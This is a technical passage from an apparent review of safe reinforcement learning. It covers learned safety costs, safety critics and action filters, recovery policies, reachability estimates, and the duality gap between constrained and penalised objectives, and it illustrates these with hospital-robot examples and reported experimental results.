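The experiments used a script with access to the true cost to generate feedback. In most tasks it gave feedback on whole episodes, but in the Goal, Push and driving tasks it gave feedback on every step. Chirra and colleagues needed finer feedback in Goal and Push because contact with the small obstacles is so brief, and in the driving tasks because an untrained agent drove so dangerously that almost every longer stretch would have been labelled unsafe. The results for whole-episode feedback therefore come from the simpler tasks. In those tasks,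 the mislabelling of safe states described earlier can make the agent too cautious. Raising the budget improved the return in one task with this problem, but the right increase is unknown in advance, and too large an increase removes the safety guarantee.

The RLSF experiments also partly test Ray and colleagues' conjecture that learned costs are easy to reuse. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with the simple robot and used it unchanged to train a four-legged one. In the Goal task, the four-legged robot had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when it trained with the true cost. The learned cost transferred, but the robot hardly performed the task in either case, so avoiding hazards was a weak test of the transfer.

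RLSF still requires the designer to know the budget. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, remove this requirement. Their evaluator accepts or rejects an episode, or the part of it up to some checkpoint, according to a rule that the agent never sees. The rule must be irreversible: once an episode has become unacceptable, nothing later can redeem it. A network reads the episode from the beginning and gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the estimated probability that the episode is still acceptable:

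$$\Pr(\text{acceptable up to step } t)=p_0\,p_1\cdots p_t .$$

This has the same form as the survival probability in the section on labels, with $1-p_t$ in place of the hazard, but here the network is used to evaluate what has already happened instead of predicting what will happen next. A factor near 1 means the step added little evidence of a violation, while a factor far below 1 means the step probably contributed to one.

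A CMDP needs costs that add up, so Low and colleagues take logarithms. Each step costs $-\log p_t$, and if the designer wants a fraction q of episodes to be acceptable, the budget is $-\log q$. At their setting of q = 0.9, the budget is 0.105. The conversion relies on Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t p_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_t\Big].$$

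A policy within the budget therefore has an estimated acceptance rate of at least 90 per cent. It may have to do much better than that, because the requirement is strictest when the network is most certain about the violations. The program limits the cost of any one step to 7 for numerical stability. If a rejected episode contains one step at that limit and acceptable episodes cost nothing, the budget allows only 1.5 per cent of episodes to be rejected.

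In the eight tasks of the main comparison, the hidden rule rejected episodes with a true cost above 25. TraCeS had an average cost below 25 in all eight. RLSF, which was given the threshold, exceeded it in one task, and PPO-Lagrangian, which was given both the threshold and the true cost, exceeded it in three. The strict conversion of the budget may partly explain this. Safety lowered the reward in some tasks. A simulated walking robot earned 2,211 points with TraCeS, 2,798 with RLSF and 2,682 with the true cost. Which method used more labelled episodes depended on the task. TraCeS used 5,830 and RLSF 3,244 in a task where a robot circles inside boundaries, while in the walking task TraCeS used 5,735 and RLSF 15,227.

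After training, the highest costs tended to appear near when the true total crossed 25, even though the network was trained only on verdicts. Low and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a person judged whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes per training run, TraCeS produced acceptable behaviour more often than RLSF. The trial is better evidence for practical use than tests with scripted feedback, but it covered only one robot and a failure that is easy to recognise.

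### A reachability value as the cost

Jiang and colleagues learn a cost that applies only once the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding failure. In their task, a car must make an emergency manoeuvre round an obstacle on a slippery road without skidding. A function h(s) is positive if the car overlaps the obstacle or its motion is unstable, and negative otherwise. The reachability value V(s) is the highest value that h will reach from state s if the car responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues predicted a similar maximum for their safety policy, but V is defined by the best available response, so it does not become outdated when the agent's policy changes.

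Jiang and colleagues learned V from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers. They expanded these to about 4.4 million samples by mirroring and shifting them. About 35 per cent of the trajectories ended in a collision. The best response is hard to estimate from records because a network may give an unrealistically good value to an action that isn't in them. So they used only recorded actions and gave safer outcomes four times the weight of riskier ones in training, which moves the estimate towards the best action that a driver took.

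They turn V into a cost between 0 and 1:

$$c(s)=\min\Big(1,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{V(s)}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big),$$

where ε is the value of V at which the cost reaches 1. This is a threshold remedy, but the threshold depends on speed and grip as well as distance. A slow car close to the obstacle pays nothing if it can still steer away, while a fast car further back may already pay. If V is exact, any positive cost means that a violation has become unavoidable. The discounted budget is 1.0, which a car uses up with one early step at full cost or about ten early steps at a cost of 0.1. It is therefore not a limit of one collision per run.

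In simulation, Jiang and colleagues trained three versions ten times each. The car avoided the obstacle in every run, but the versions differed in whether it then returned to its lane and reached a target beyond the obstacle without leaving the road or turning too far.

| Cost | Multiplier update | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability value V | PID | 100% |
| Current value h only | PID | 70% |
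| Reachability value V | Ordinary | 90% |

Looking ahead helped in three of ten runs. The advantage of PID control over the ordinary update rests on a single run, although training was also steadier with PID control. The reward also penalised collisions, leaving the road and turning too far, so these results do not show what the constraint would achieve alone.

The paper also reports one comparison in a production car, travelling at about 15 metres per second with a stationary obstacle, between the learned policy and a planner with a model predictive controller. The learned policy kept slightly more distance from the obstacle and steered more gently. The car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second with the learned policy and 1.24 with the other controller, and its largest steering angles were 5.0 and 11.3 degrees respectively.

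### Demonstrations and language models

Some methods infer costs from demonstrations by people who already behave safely. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses drivers who have different destinations but obey the same rules. It describes each driver by the expected totals of several features, such as speeding or driving too close to other cars, and assumes that every true cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two drivers are within all the budgets, a driver who randomly imitates one or the other is within them too. The method therefore permits every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, and expresses the edges of this region as costs and budgets for a new task. Every permitted policy is safe if the totals are exact, but the agent has little freedom if the demonstrations are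 few and similar. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) criticise other methods, which judge a whole path by multiplying the estimated safety of every step. A path of 100 steps then scores only 0.37 even if each step is estimated to be 99 per cent safe, so the agent may become very conservative. Their method estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones and combines this with the reward in a single value, without recovering a cost. This helps the agent return to familiar states after leaving them.

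Dai, Pan and colleagues also applied a separate cost to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked people to compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learned a cost that is positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The researchers then trained the language model for reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost under a limit. Because costs can be negative, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones, just as dockings offset falls in the corridor. Peng, Guo and colleagues identified this weakness in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Their method penalises violations on each prompt separately, so a safe answer to one prompt cannot offset an unsafe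 answer to another.

### Why a budget of zero did not stop violations

In Safety Gym, He and colleagues found that setting the budget to zero did not prevent all harm. With an indicator cost and a budget of 0.5, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian brought the average cost down to 0.5. With a budget of zero, both still violated the constraint after training had settled. Negative budgets, which no policy can meet, did not solve the problem either. At −1, CPO reached zero violations but lost much of its reward because it only reduced cost and neglected the task. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero.

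He and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the indicator cost, which gives no warning before a violation. As violations become rare, fewer batches contain any cost to learn from. The multiplier cannot fall when the budget is zero, but it rises more slowly as violations decline, because each increase is proportional to the violations that remain.

AutoCost adds a second cost and uses an evolutionary search to find it. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that takes only hazard sensor readings as input. The search starts with 50 random candidates and trains one CPO agent and one PPO-Lagrangian agent with each. It keeps the 10% of candidates with the fewest true violations. If more than 10% have no violations, it chooses among those by highest reward. It then randomly changes the parameters of the kept candidates to create the next generation. Seven generations of 50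 candidates require about 700 training runs.

With the winning cost, both algorithms reached zero violations on the training task and on three tasks with a different goal or type of obstacle. Both also reached zero with a wheeled robot, but only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded with a four-legged one, because CPO never learned the task. The cost transferred between tasks as well as robots, which supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture more directly than RLSF's transfer did. However, agents with the extra cost earned less reward, and He and colleagues warn that the cost depends on the features of Safety Gym. The violations were also counted over a finite number of episodes, so a count of zero does not guarantee that the agents will never violate a constraint.

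The evolved network imposes a cost on the agent in a band around each hazard, much as a distance threshold would. A hand-made safety margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but reward was much lower. Without the original indicator, the evolved cost led to fewer violations than the indicator alone but did not eliminate them.

The agents never met the zero budget on the combined cost because they kept entering the band around the hazards, but they stopped entering the hazards themselves. The extra cost therefore made the agents safer by moving their violations into the band, where they did no harm. A cost based on steps to failure could provide a similar band without hundreds of training runs, but the budget would then no longer represent how much harm the designer accepts, and the designer would still have to count the true violations separately.

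## Using the prediction at each step

A budget on the average cost does not determine what the hospital robot does at the top of the stairs on a particular trip. Ganai, Gong and colleagues argue in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a budget is too weak for hard requirements such as avoiding collisions, and that finding a suitable value often takes a lot of tuning. The alternative is to use the predicted danger in every state, either to restrict the agent's next action or to inform its choice.

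### Blocking dangerous actions

In 2020 Srinivasan and colleagues used a safety critic to filter actions. The critic in their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s. The program rules out every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε and rescales the policy's probabilities for the rest:

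$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s)/Z(s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where Z(s) is the total probability of the permitted actions. Suppose the robot's policy is to drive straight past the stairs with probability 0.6, swing wide with probability 0.3 and stop with probability 0.1, and the critic's estimates for these actions are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. With ε = 0.1, the robot never drives straight on. It swings wide 75 per cent of the time and stops 25 per cent of the time, however much reward the straight route offers.

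Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, so the program samples several and discards those whose estimates are above the threshold. It then picks one of the rest, favouring those more probable under the policy. If none is left, it takes the sampled action with the lowest estimate. In the experiments, actions chosen this way typically steadied the robot but left it little chance to earn reward for the rest of the episode.

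The critic needs examples of failure, so training has two phases. In the first, the agent trains on an easier task where failures do little damage, for example in simulation or at low speed. The program picks actions just below the threshold, because these give the critic the most information about where the boundary lies. In the second phase, the agent learns a harder task with the filter on, and a Lagrange multiplier penalises the policy for proposing actions that the filter would block.

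Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with unsteady steps had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It fell 1 per cent of the time while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. With the same algorithm but no critic, it fell about three times as often. In the third, a five-fingered hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube had to turn it one and a half times as far. With SQRL, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the unfiltered agent became better at turning it.

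The threshold also changed the agent's route. At 0.05 the agent took the long way round the lava, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. A designer can therefore use ε to adjust how much risk the agent takes, but ε is not the probability of failure. With the default settings of ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.7, an exact critic gives a guaranteed failure six steps away a score of 0.118, so the filter blocks it, but one seven steps away scores 0.082 and passes. A robot with a 4.7 per cent chance of falling at every step scores 0.099, so the filter never intervenes, even though the robot has a more than 99 per cent chance of falling within 100 steps.

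Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays within ε throughout the second phase, under four assumptions that they do not make in their experiments:

- the critic is exact;
- the first phase covered every state and action that occurs in the second;
- any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε;
- every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

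The last assumption is too weak for the proof. A state in which every action causes a fall nine times out of ten satisfies it, but the filter has no acceptable action there. In practice, the critic was also far from exact. Early in training, it overestimated the risk of a fall so much that the filter would have rejected most useful actions, so Srinivasan and colleagues calculated the critic's training targets using future actions from the unfiltered policy.

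### What one number hides

A filter that uses a single discounted number can block the less urgent of two dangers and allow the more urgent one. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the filter blocks any action that scores above 0.5. An action that leads to certain failure in six steps scores $0.9^6 = 0.53$, so the filter blocks it. An action with a 50% chance of failure at the next step, and no danger after that, scores $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the filter allows it.

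Changing the threshold cannot reverse this order. A threshold of 0.4 blocks both actions and one of 0.6 allows both, but no threshold blocks only the second. Changing the discount factor can reverse it:

| Danger | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure in 6 steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Even chance of failure at the next step | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Below a γ of about 0.87, the even chance scores higher. The discount factor determines how much delay offsets a higher probability of failure. A designer who chooses it only to stabilise training makes this decision without noticing.

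The score also does not show whether the robot can still escape. If an action has an even chance of causing a fall at the next step, the robot must avoid it now, because there will be no time to react afterwards. A failure six steps away may be certain only if the robot keeps following its present policy, in which case it has several more moves in which to turn away. But if the robot is already sliding, blocking one action will not save it. Even a distribution over step counts would not distinguish between these last two cases.

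### Handing control to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues also began with a safety critic in 2020, but their method, Recovery RL, uses it to switch between two policies. They argue that exploring to learn the task conflicts with avoiding danger if a single policy must do both. The task policy therefore only maximises reward, while the recovery policy only minimises the critic's estimate of danger. At each step the task policy proposes an action. If the estimate for that action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues later used a similar switch, based on the number of steps home.

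When the recovery policy overrides an unsafe action, the program records the action the task policy proposed, together with what happened. For example, if the task policy proposes driving towards the stairs and the recovery policy turns the robot round, the program records the turn as the result of driving towards the stairs. This teaches the task policy that its unsafe proposals do not work. If the program recorded the turn as the action taken, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep repeating it. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

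Both the critic and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded failures. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle from various positions. For a task in which a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good results. Skipping this initial training worsened results much more than skipping further updates during the task.

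They tested the method on six simulated tasks: three in which the agent knew its position in a plane, one in which it saw only images of a maze, and two with blocks. Four of the alternatives used the same type of critic with the same recorded data. One subtracted the critic's estimate from the reward, two multiplied it by an adjustable penalty weight when updating the policy, and SQRL added a filter. The comparison therefore concerns how best to use a prediction, not how to learn one. The measure was

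$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1},$$

counted over the whole of training. By this measure Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. The alternatives typically completed the task about as often but had many more violations.

The ratio strongly favours agents with very few violations. For example, 100 successes with 1 violation score the same as 1,009 successes with 19. Thananjeyan and colleagues also chose the critic's discount factor and threshold to suit Recovery RL, then used the same values for the alternatives. They did tune the alternatives' penalty weights and found that the results depended heavily on these weights, whereas Recovery RL worked well over a range of thresholds.

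In a physical test, a research version of a surgical robot, guided by camera images, had to move the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the better of two alternatives. Each method was trained three times.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the remaining violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the robot did much better than one that chose its actions directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the robot could use the critic's prediction to decide when to call a human supervisor.

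The critic's discount factor was hard to set here too. With a larger factor, the critic predicted danger further from the obstacles, but if the factor was too large, it rated almost the whole map as dangerous and could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

### Whether failure can still be avoided

RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization), a method by Ganai and colleagues, addresses the question that the single score does not answer. They define φ(s) as the probability that a policy ever reaches an unsafe state from s. A network can learn φ by bootstrapping without a discount factor. The important quantity is φ\*(s), the value of φ under the safest available policy.

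In the corridor, the recorded danger is much higher than the unavoidable danger. Cells 1 and 2 had discounted labels of 0.9 and 0.81, although a robot there can turn round. If its moves always work, φ\* is 0 in every cell except the pit. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going the wrong way, φ\* is about 1 in 100 in cell 1 and about 1 in a million in cell 3.

RESPO chooses the policy that maximises

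$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(1-\varphi^*(s)\big)\,V_r(s)-\varphi^*(s)\,V_c(s)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(s)=0\ \text{ with probability } 1-\varphi^*(s),$$

where s is the starting state, and $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected discounted totals of reward and cost from there. Where φ\* is 0, the agent maximises reward but may incur no cost at all. Where φ\* is 1, it ignores the reward and keeps the total cost as low as possible. In between, the objective is a weighted sum of reward and cost, and the chance of unavoidable failure sets the weights. The constraint is harder to interpret there, because $V_c$ is an average, which is either zero or not.

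Once a failure has become unavoidable, minimising the total cost can lead to different behaviour from minimising the worst violation, which is the goal of Li and colleagues' more recent method. Suppose the robot has already struck a trolley, a violation of size 3, and can either back away or keep scraping along it, with further violations of size 2. Backing away lowers the total cost, but the worst violation is 3 either way, so an agent that minimises only the worst violation has no reason to back away.

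Ganai and colleagues prove that if moves have predictable results and some policy can bring the agent back to safety, their objective leads it back with the lowest possible discounted cost, provided the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. Suppose backing away costs the robot 5 at once and staying costs 1 per step forever. The discounted cost of staying is 100 at γ = 0.99, so the robot leaves, but only 3.3 at γ = 0.7, so it stays.

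They prove that, in the stochastic case, their algorithms converge to a policy that is at least locally optimal. They report high rewards with few or no violations in Safety Gym and other simulated robot tasks. However, the agent has to learn φ\* from experience. If it has never found the manoeuvre that would prevent a failure, it will treat that failure as unavoidable and give too little weight to its task.

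### Correcting the actions of a walking robot

More recent filters adjust an action instead of rejecting it. Ju and colleagues (2026) built one for a four-legged robot, using the safety critic mentioned earlier, which predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. They consider a one-step check too short-sighted because a robot that clips its foot often doesn't fall until several steps later.

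Five networks each give a safety score h, and the program averages the most pessimistic 40 per cent. With the paper's settings, the score after the next step must satisfy

$$h_{t+1}\;\ge\;h_t-\tfrac12\big(h_t-\tfrac12\big).$$

The score may therefore fall at most halfway towards 0.5 in one step. From 0.9 it may drop to 0.7, and from there to 0.6. If the score is below 0.5, it must rise at least halfway towards 0.5, so a score of 0.3 must rise to at least 0.4.

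If the policy's action $u_0$ would break this rule by an amount δ, the safety layer replaces it with

$$u = u_0+\frac{\delta}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\kappa}\,g ,$$

where g measures how the score changes with each motor command, σ is the disagreement among the five networks, and κ is a constant. For a single motor, if raising the command by 1 unit raises the score by 0.2 and the score would be 0.1 too low, the layer raises the command by 0.5. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, but at the paper's κ of 1,000 this matters only when the action has almost no effect on the score.

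The correction is a simple formula, so it takes little computing time and can stay in place while the policy trains. An extra term in training rewards the policy for proposing actions close to the corrected ones, so the layer intervenes less.

Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2 robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground while varying how often it was disturbed, either by large random errors in its motor commands or by shoves twice as strong as in training. They compared the new method with PPO alone and with PPO plus a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. They report success rates only as curves, without exact figures. Under errors in the motor commands, PPO's success rate collapsed even when the errors were rare, while both filters kept it much higher. Under shoves, all three success rates fell more gradually. The new method had the highest success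 rate in both tests, with the largest advantage when disturbances were frequent.

They also compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. With a horizon of 1, the robot reacted too late to strong disturbances. With 50, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes even the success rate. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, not 25.

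The paper also compares the new critic with SafeFall, a 2025 method that predicts falls in humanoid robots. The critic gave its first warning about 30 steps before a failure on flat ground and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 12 and 17 for SafeFall. It missed fewer failures but gave more false alarms. The paper reports that its false-alarm and miss rates were 6 to 18 per cent, yet its accuracy was only about 60 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the warnings are.

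The layer also depends on how the critic predicts the effect of an action. A version using the simulator's standard model of the robot sometimes predicted danger where there was none, because the disturbed robot no longer behaved like the model. A version that learned the effect of actions from data performed better under shoves, but worse when errors in the motor commands were frequent.

### Giving the agent the prediction and restricting nothing

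Mani and colleagues (2025) think that restricting exploration can make agents too cautious. An agent that receives heavy penalties early in training may come to treat almost every state as dangerous, so it stays in a small region and never collects the experience that would correct its estimates. This is a form of *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of early experience on a learning agent.

Their remedy is to add the 10 or 20 probabilities from the steps-to-cost network to the policy's input at each step. The agent can learn from experience when to act on them. The prediction itself doesn't block actions or add a penalty, but the algorithm that trains the policy may still enforce a budget.

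They first demonstrated the problem in Island Navigation, a grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. To prevent the agent from memorising a route, they picked one of four maps at random for each episode. A DQN, the kind of agent that Lipton and colleagues used, gave every state a similarly low value and ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. A second DQN, which also received the number of cells to the nearest water, learned low values beside the water and high values further away, explored more of the island and found the best policy.

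Mani and colleagues supplied the exact distance, so this result shows that the information is useful, but not that an agent can learn it. The result is still striking because both agents saw an image of the whole island and could in principle have worked out the distance themselves.

In the main experiments, the agent learned the prediction while learning its task. A simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, a car had to drive through traffic, and a simple robot had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards in Safety Gym. Mani and colleagues added the prediction to four constrained algorithms, including CPO and CRPO. CRPO alternates between raising the reward and reducing the cost. The table gives averages over five training runs.

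| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with prediction | CRPO | CRPO with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4,154 | 7,176 | 7,893 | 8,800 |
| Pen: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| Driving: success rate | 9% | 47% | 22% | 53% |
| Driving: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 | 2,966 | 2,889 |
| Goals: return | 6.25 | 11.63 | 7.49 | 10.49 |
| Goals: cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
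| Buttons: return | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.47 | 3.12 |
| Buttons: cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

Every measure improved, and the same was true for the other two algorithms. In Safety Gym the reward rose much more than the cost fell. The cost budget there was 10 per episode, or 1 per 100 steps, so both algorithms in the table still exceeded it on average over training. The driving results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for CPO with the prediction. The hand still dropped the pen more than 4,600 times, which would be unacceptable for most real robots.

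The prediction helped most when the agent's observations were complex. With laser distance readings, it raised CPO's return on the goal task by about 80 per cent. With camera images, the return more than tripled, from 2.5 to 8.1, and the excess over the budget fell by 30 per cent.

Mani and colleagues also tested whether the prediction transfers between tasks by training it on the button task and using it unchanged on the goal task. The agent learned faster than CPO without a prediction, but ended up performing worse than an agent that learned its prediction on the goal task, because the two tasks have different hazards. When they continued training the transferred prediction on the goal task, the agent matched the other agent's final performance and met its budget sooner. The unchanged prediction also worked with budgets other than the one used in training. These results give some support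 to Ray and colleagues' conjecture about reusing learned costs, although the agent here used the prediction as an input rather than a cost.

CPO did not improve when given a single probability of failure under the current policy instead of a distribution, probably because it already estimates future cost. It did improve with a distribution trained only on the current policy, which suggests that the timing of failures is useful. In the driving task, performance improved as the horizon grew to about 50 steps and then levelled off. Narrower bins also worked better, so the four-step bins in the main experiments may have lost useful detail.

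The evidence on whether restrictions make agents timid is mixed. With CPO, lowering the budget on the pen task to 0.01 left the hand motionless. Mani and colleagues had to allow a budget of 0.1 on this task because agents learned nothing with a budget of zero. A filter designed to overestimate risk also kept costs low but reduced reward, and adding the step distribution improved its performance. However, the four-legged robot learned faster with SQRL's filter because the robot lost less time to falls. It had already practised walking where falls did little harm, so it did not have to learn caution and the task at the same time.

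A designer can therefore combine the two approaches by using the distribution as an input and keeping a filter for the most dangerous actions, since the policy could otherwise ignore a warning. The distribution also misses failures beyond its horizon and does not distinguish degrees of harm. If the designer of the hospital robot labels both a brushed sleeve and a fall down the stairs as unsafe, a prediction of "failure in three steps" could mean either one.

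## Whether a weighted sum can replace a constraint

The Safety Gym argument showed that nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement in advance, but it left open whether one always exists. Supporters of a single reward think it does, so they regard a constraint as a penalty whose weight is still unknown. Their opponents reply that for some tasks no fixed weight can replace the constraint.

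The reward hypothesis would settle the dispute in favour of the single reward if it held for every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify exactly which goals it covers. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a class of problems that includes constrained ones, and shows that they cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the state and action and never changes over time, such as a penalty with a fixed weight.

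### One risky decision

A single decision shows the difficulty. Suppose the hospital robot can take a risky action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a safe action, with a reward and cost of 0. The budget limits the expected cost to 0.5. If the robot takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is 10p and its expected cost is p. The best policy within the budget therefore takes each action with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 5.

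With a penalty weight w, the robot maximises 10p − wp = (10 − w)p instead.

| Penalty weight | Best policy for the weighted sum | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Always risky | 10 | 1 |
| Exactly 10 | Any mixture | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 10 | Always safe | 0 | 0 |

No weight makes the even mixture the only best policy. An early study, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), adjusted the weight until the policy met the constraint, but acknowledged that the resulting policy is generally suboptimal for the constrained problem. In this example, that policy would earn 0 instead of 5.

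The loss is smaller when the robot has many separate decisions to make. Suppose it has ten, each with a risky action that has a safety cost of 1, and the rewards for these actions are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. With a budget of 4.5, the best policy always takes the four most rewarding risks, takes the fifth half the time, and earns 37. With any weight between 6 and 7, the robot takes only the first four and earns 34, which is 8 per cent less. The designer still has to find such a weight.

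The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) also shows that, under a constraint, the best behaviour in one state can depend on how often episodes start in others, whereas in an ordinary decision problem one policy is best wherever the episode starts. In the post's example, a risky move from the left-hand state earns 1 point of reward and has a cost of 1, every episode that starts on the right has a cost of −1, and the average cost must not exceed zero. If half the episodes start on the left, the agent can always take the risk there. If three quarters do, it can take the risk in only a third of those episodes.

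### The zero duality gap

The best evidence that constraints and weights are equivalent is a theorem from 2019. For a multiplier λ, let D(λ) be the highest value that any policy can reach on the penalised problem:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\Big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

D(λ) is never below the best reward within the budget, because the penalty term subtracts nothing from the reward of a policy within budget. The *duality gap* is the lowest value of D minus that best reward. In the one-decision example, D is 6 at λ = 8, 5 at λ = 10 and 6 at λ = 12. Its lowest value is 5, which is also the best reward within the budget, so the gap is zero.

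*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for every CMDP that meets three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded. Some policy must have an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The agent must be free to use any policy, including those that choose randomly among actions.

The proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its reward and cost are averages too. If one policy is best for a budget of 0.2 and another for 0.6, the third meets a budget of 0.4 and earns the average of their rewards. A plot of the best achievable reward against the budget therefore never falls below the straight line between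 any two of its points. Together with Slater's condition, this implies that the duality gap is zero.

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. If it can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the duality gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. Paternain and colleagues point out that a large enough network can make ε as small as required. But they acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of an action, and sometimes its variance, so these networks cannot represent arbitrary mixtures.

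A test of the theory used a grid world where the shortest route to the goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. Computing the best policy exactly for each multiplier effectively closed the gap. The gap closed more slowly when the agent took one ordinary learning step per multiplier update. It grew when the agent had to treat large blocks of cells alike, and with the largest blocks the agent found no successful policy.

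### Why the best weight may not find the best policy

A zero gap means that two values are equal, but it does not determine which policy training will return. With λ = 10, the robot's penalised value is 10p − 10(p − 0.5) = 5 for every p, so training with this optimal weight could return the even mixture, the always-risky policy or anything in between.

The 2020 blog post explains why this happens so often. Any ordinary decision problem has a best policy that never randomises, so training with the best weight can return such a policy, which is wrong if the constrained problem requires a random mixture. The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but only random play remains safe if the opponent adapts.

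*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that looks more like a real task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time monitoring each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From either region it can stay or return to the base, and from the base it must go to one of the regions. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

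Suppose the agent gets 1 point per step at the base, and λ₁ and λ₂ points per step in the two regions. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays forever in the region with that weight. If both equal 1, every policy has the same score. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the solutions to the constrained problem are among the best policies for the best weights. Fixed weights are therefore enough if there is only one such policy, but here every policy is tied for best, including those that violate the constraints.

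Letting training adjust the weights doesn't remove the problem. The agent switches between staying in one region and leaving it, and only the average over many updates meets the requirement. Stopping training at an arbitrary update can therefore produce a policy that doesn't meet it. The hospital robot that alternated between the stairs and the detour had the same defect.

One remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training. The agent first learns a good policy for every combination of multipliers, which it receives as part of its state. During use, each multiplier rises while its requirement is not being met and falls while it is being exceeded, so it tracks the accumulated shortfall. Under the method's assumptions, the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and the reward is close to the best possible. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20, 15,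 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, so a hospital that cares about each trip would need a stricter one.

### When the gap is not zero

The theorem depends on random policies, which may be hard to justify. According to the 2020 post, engineers must be able to explain and reproduce what an autonomous car does, and random choices make this difficult. Without random policies, the only policy within budget in the one-decision example is the always-safe one, which has a reward of 0. The lowest value of D is still 5, so the gap is 5. Excluding random policies also makes the search harder. The post includes a proof that checking whether any non-random policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

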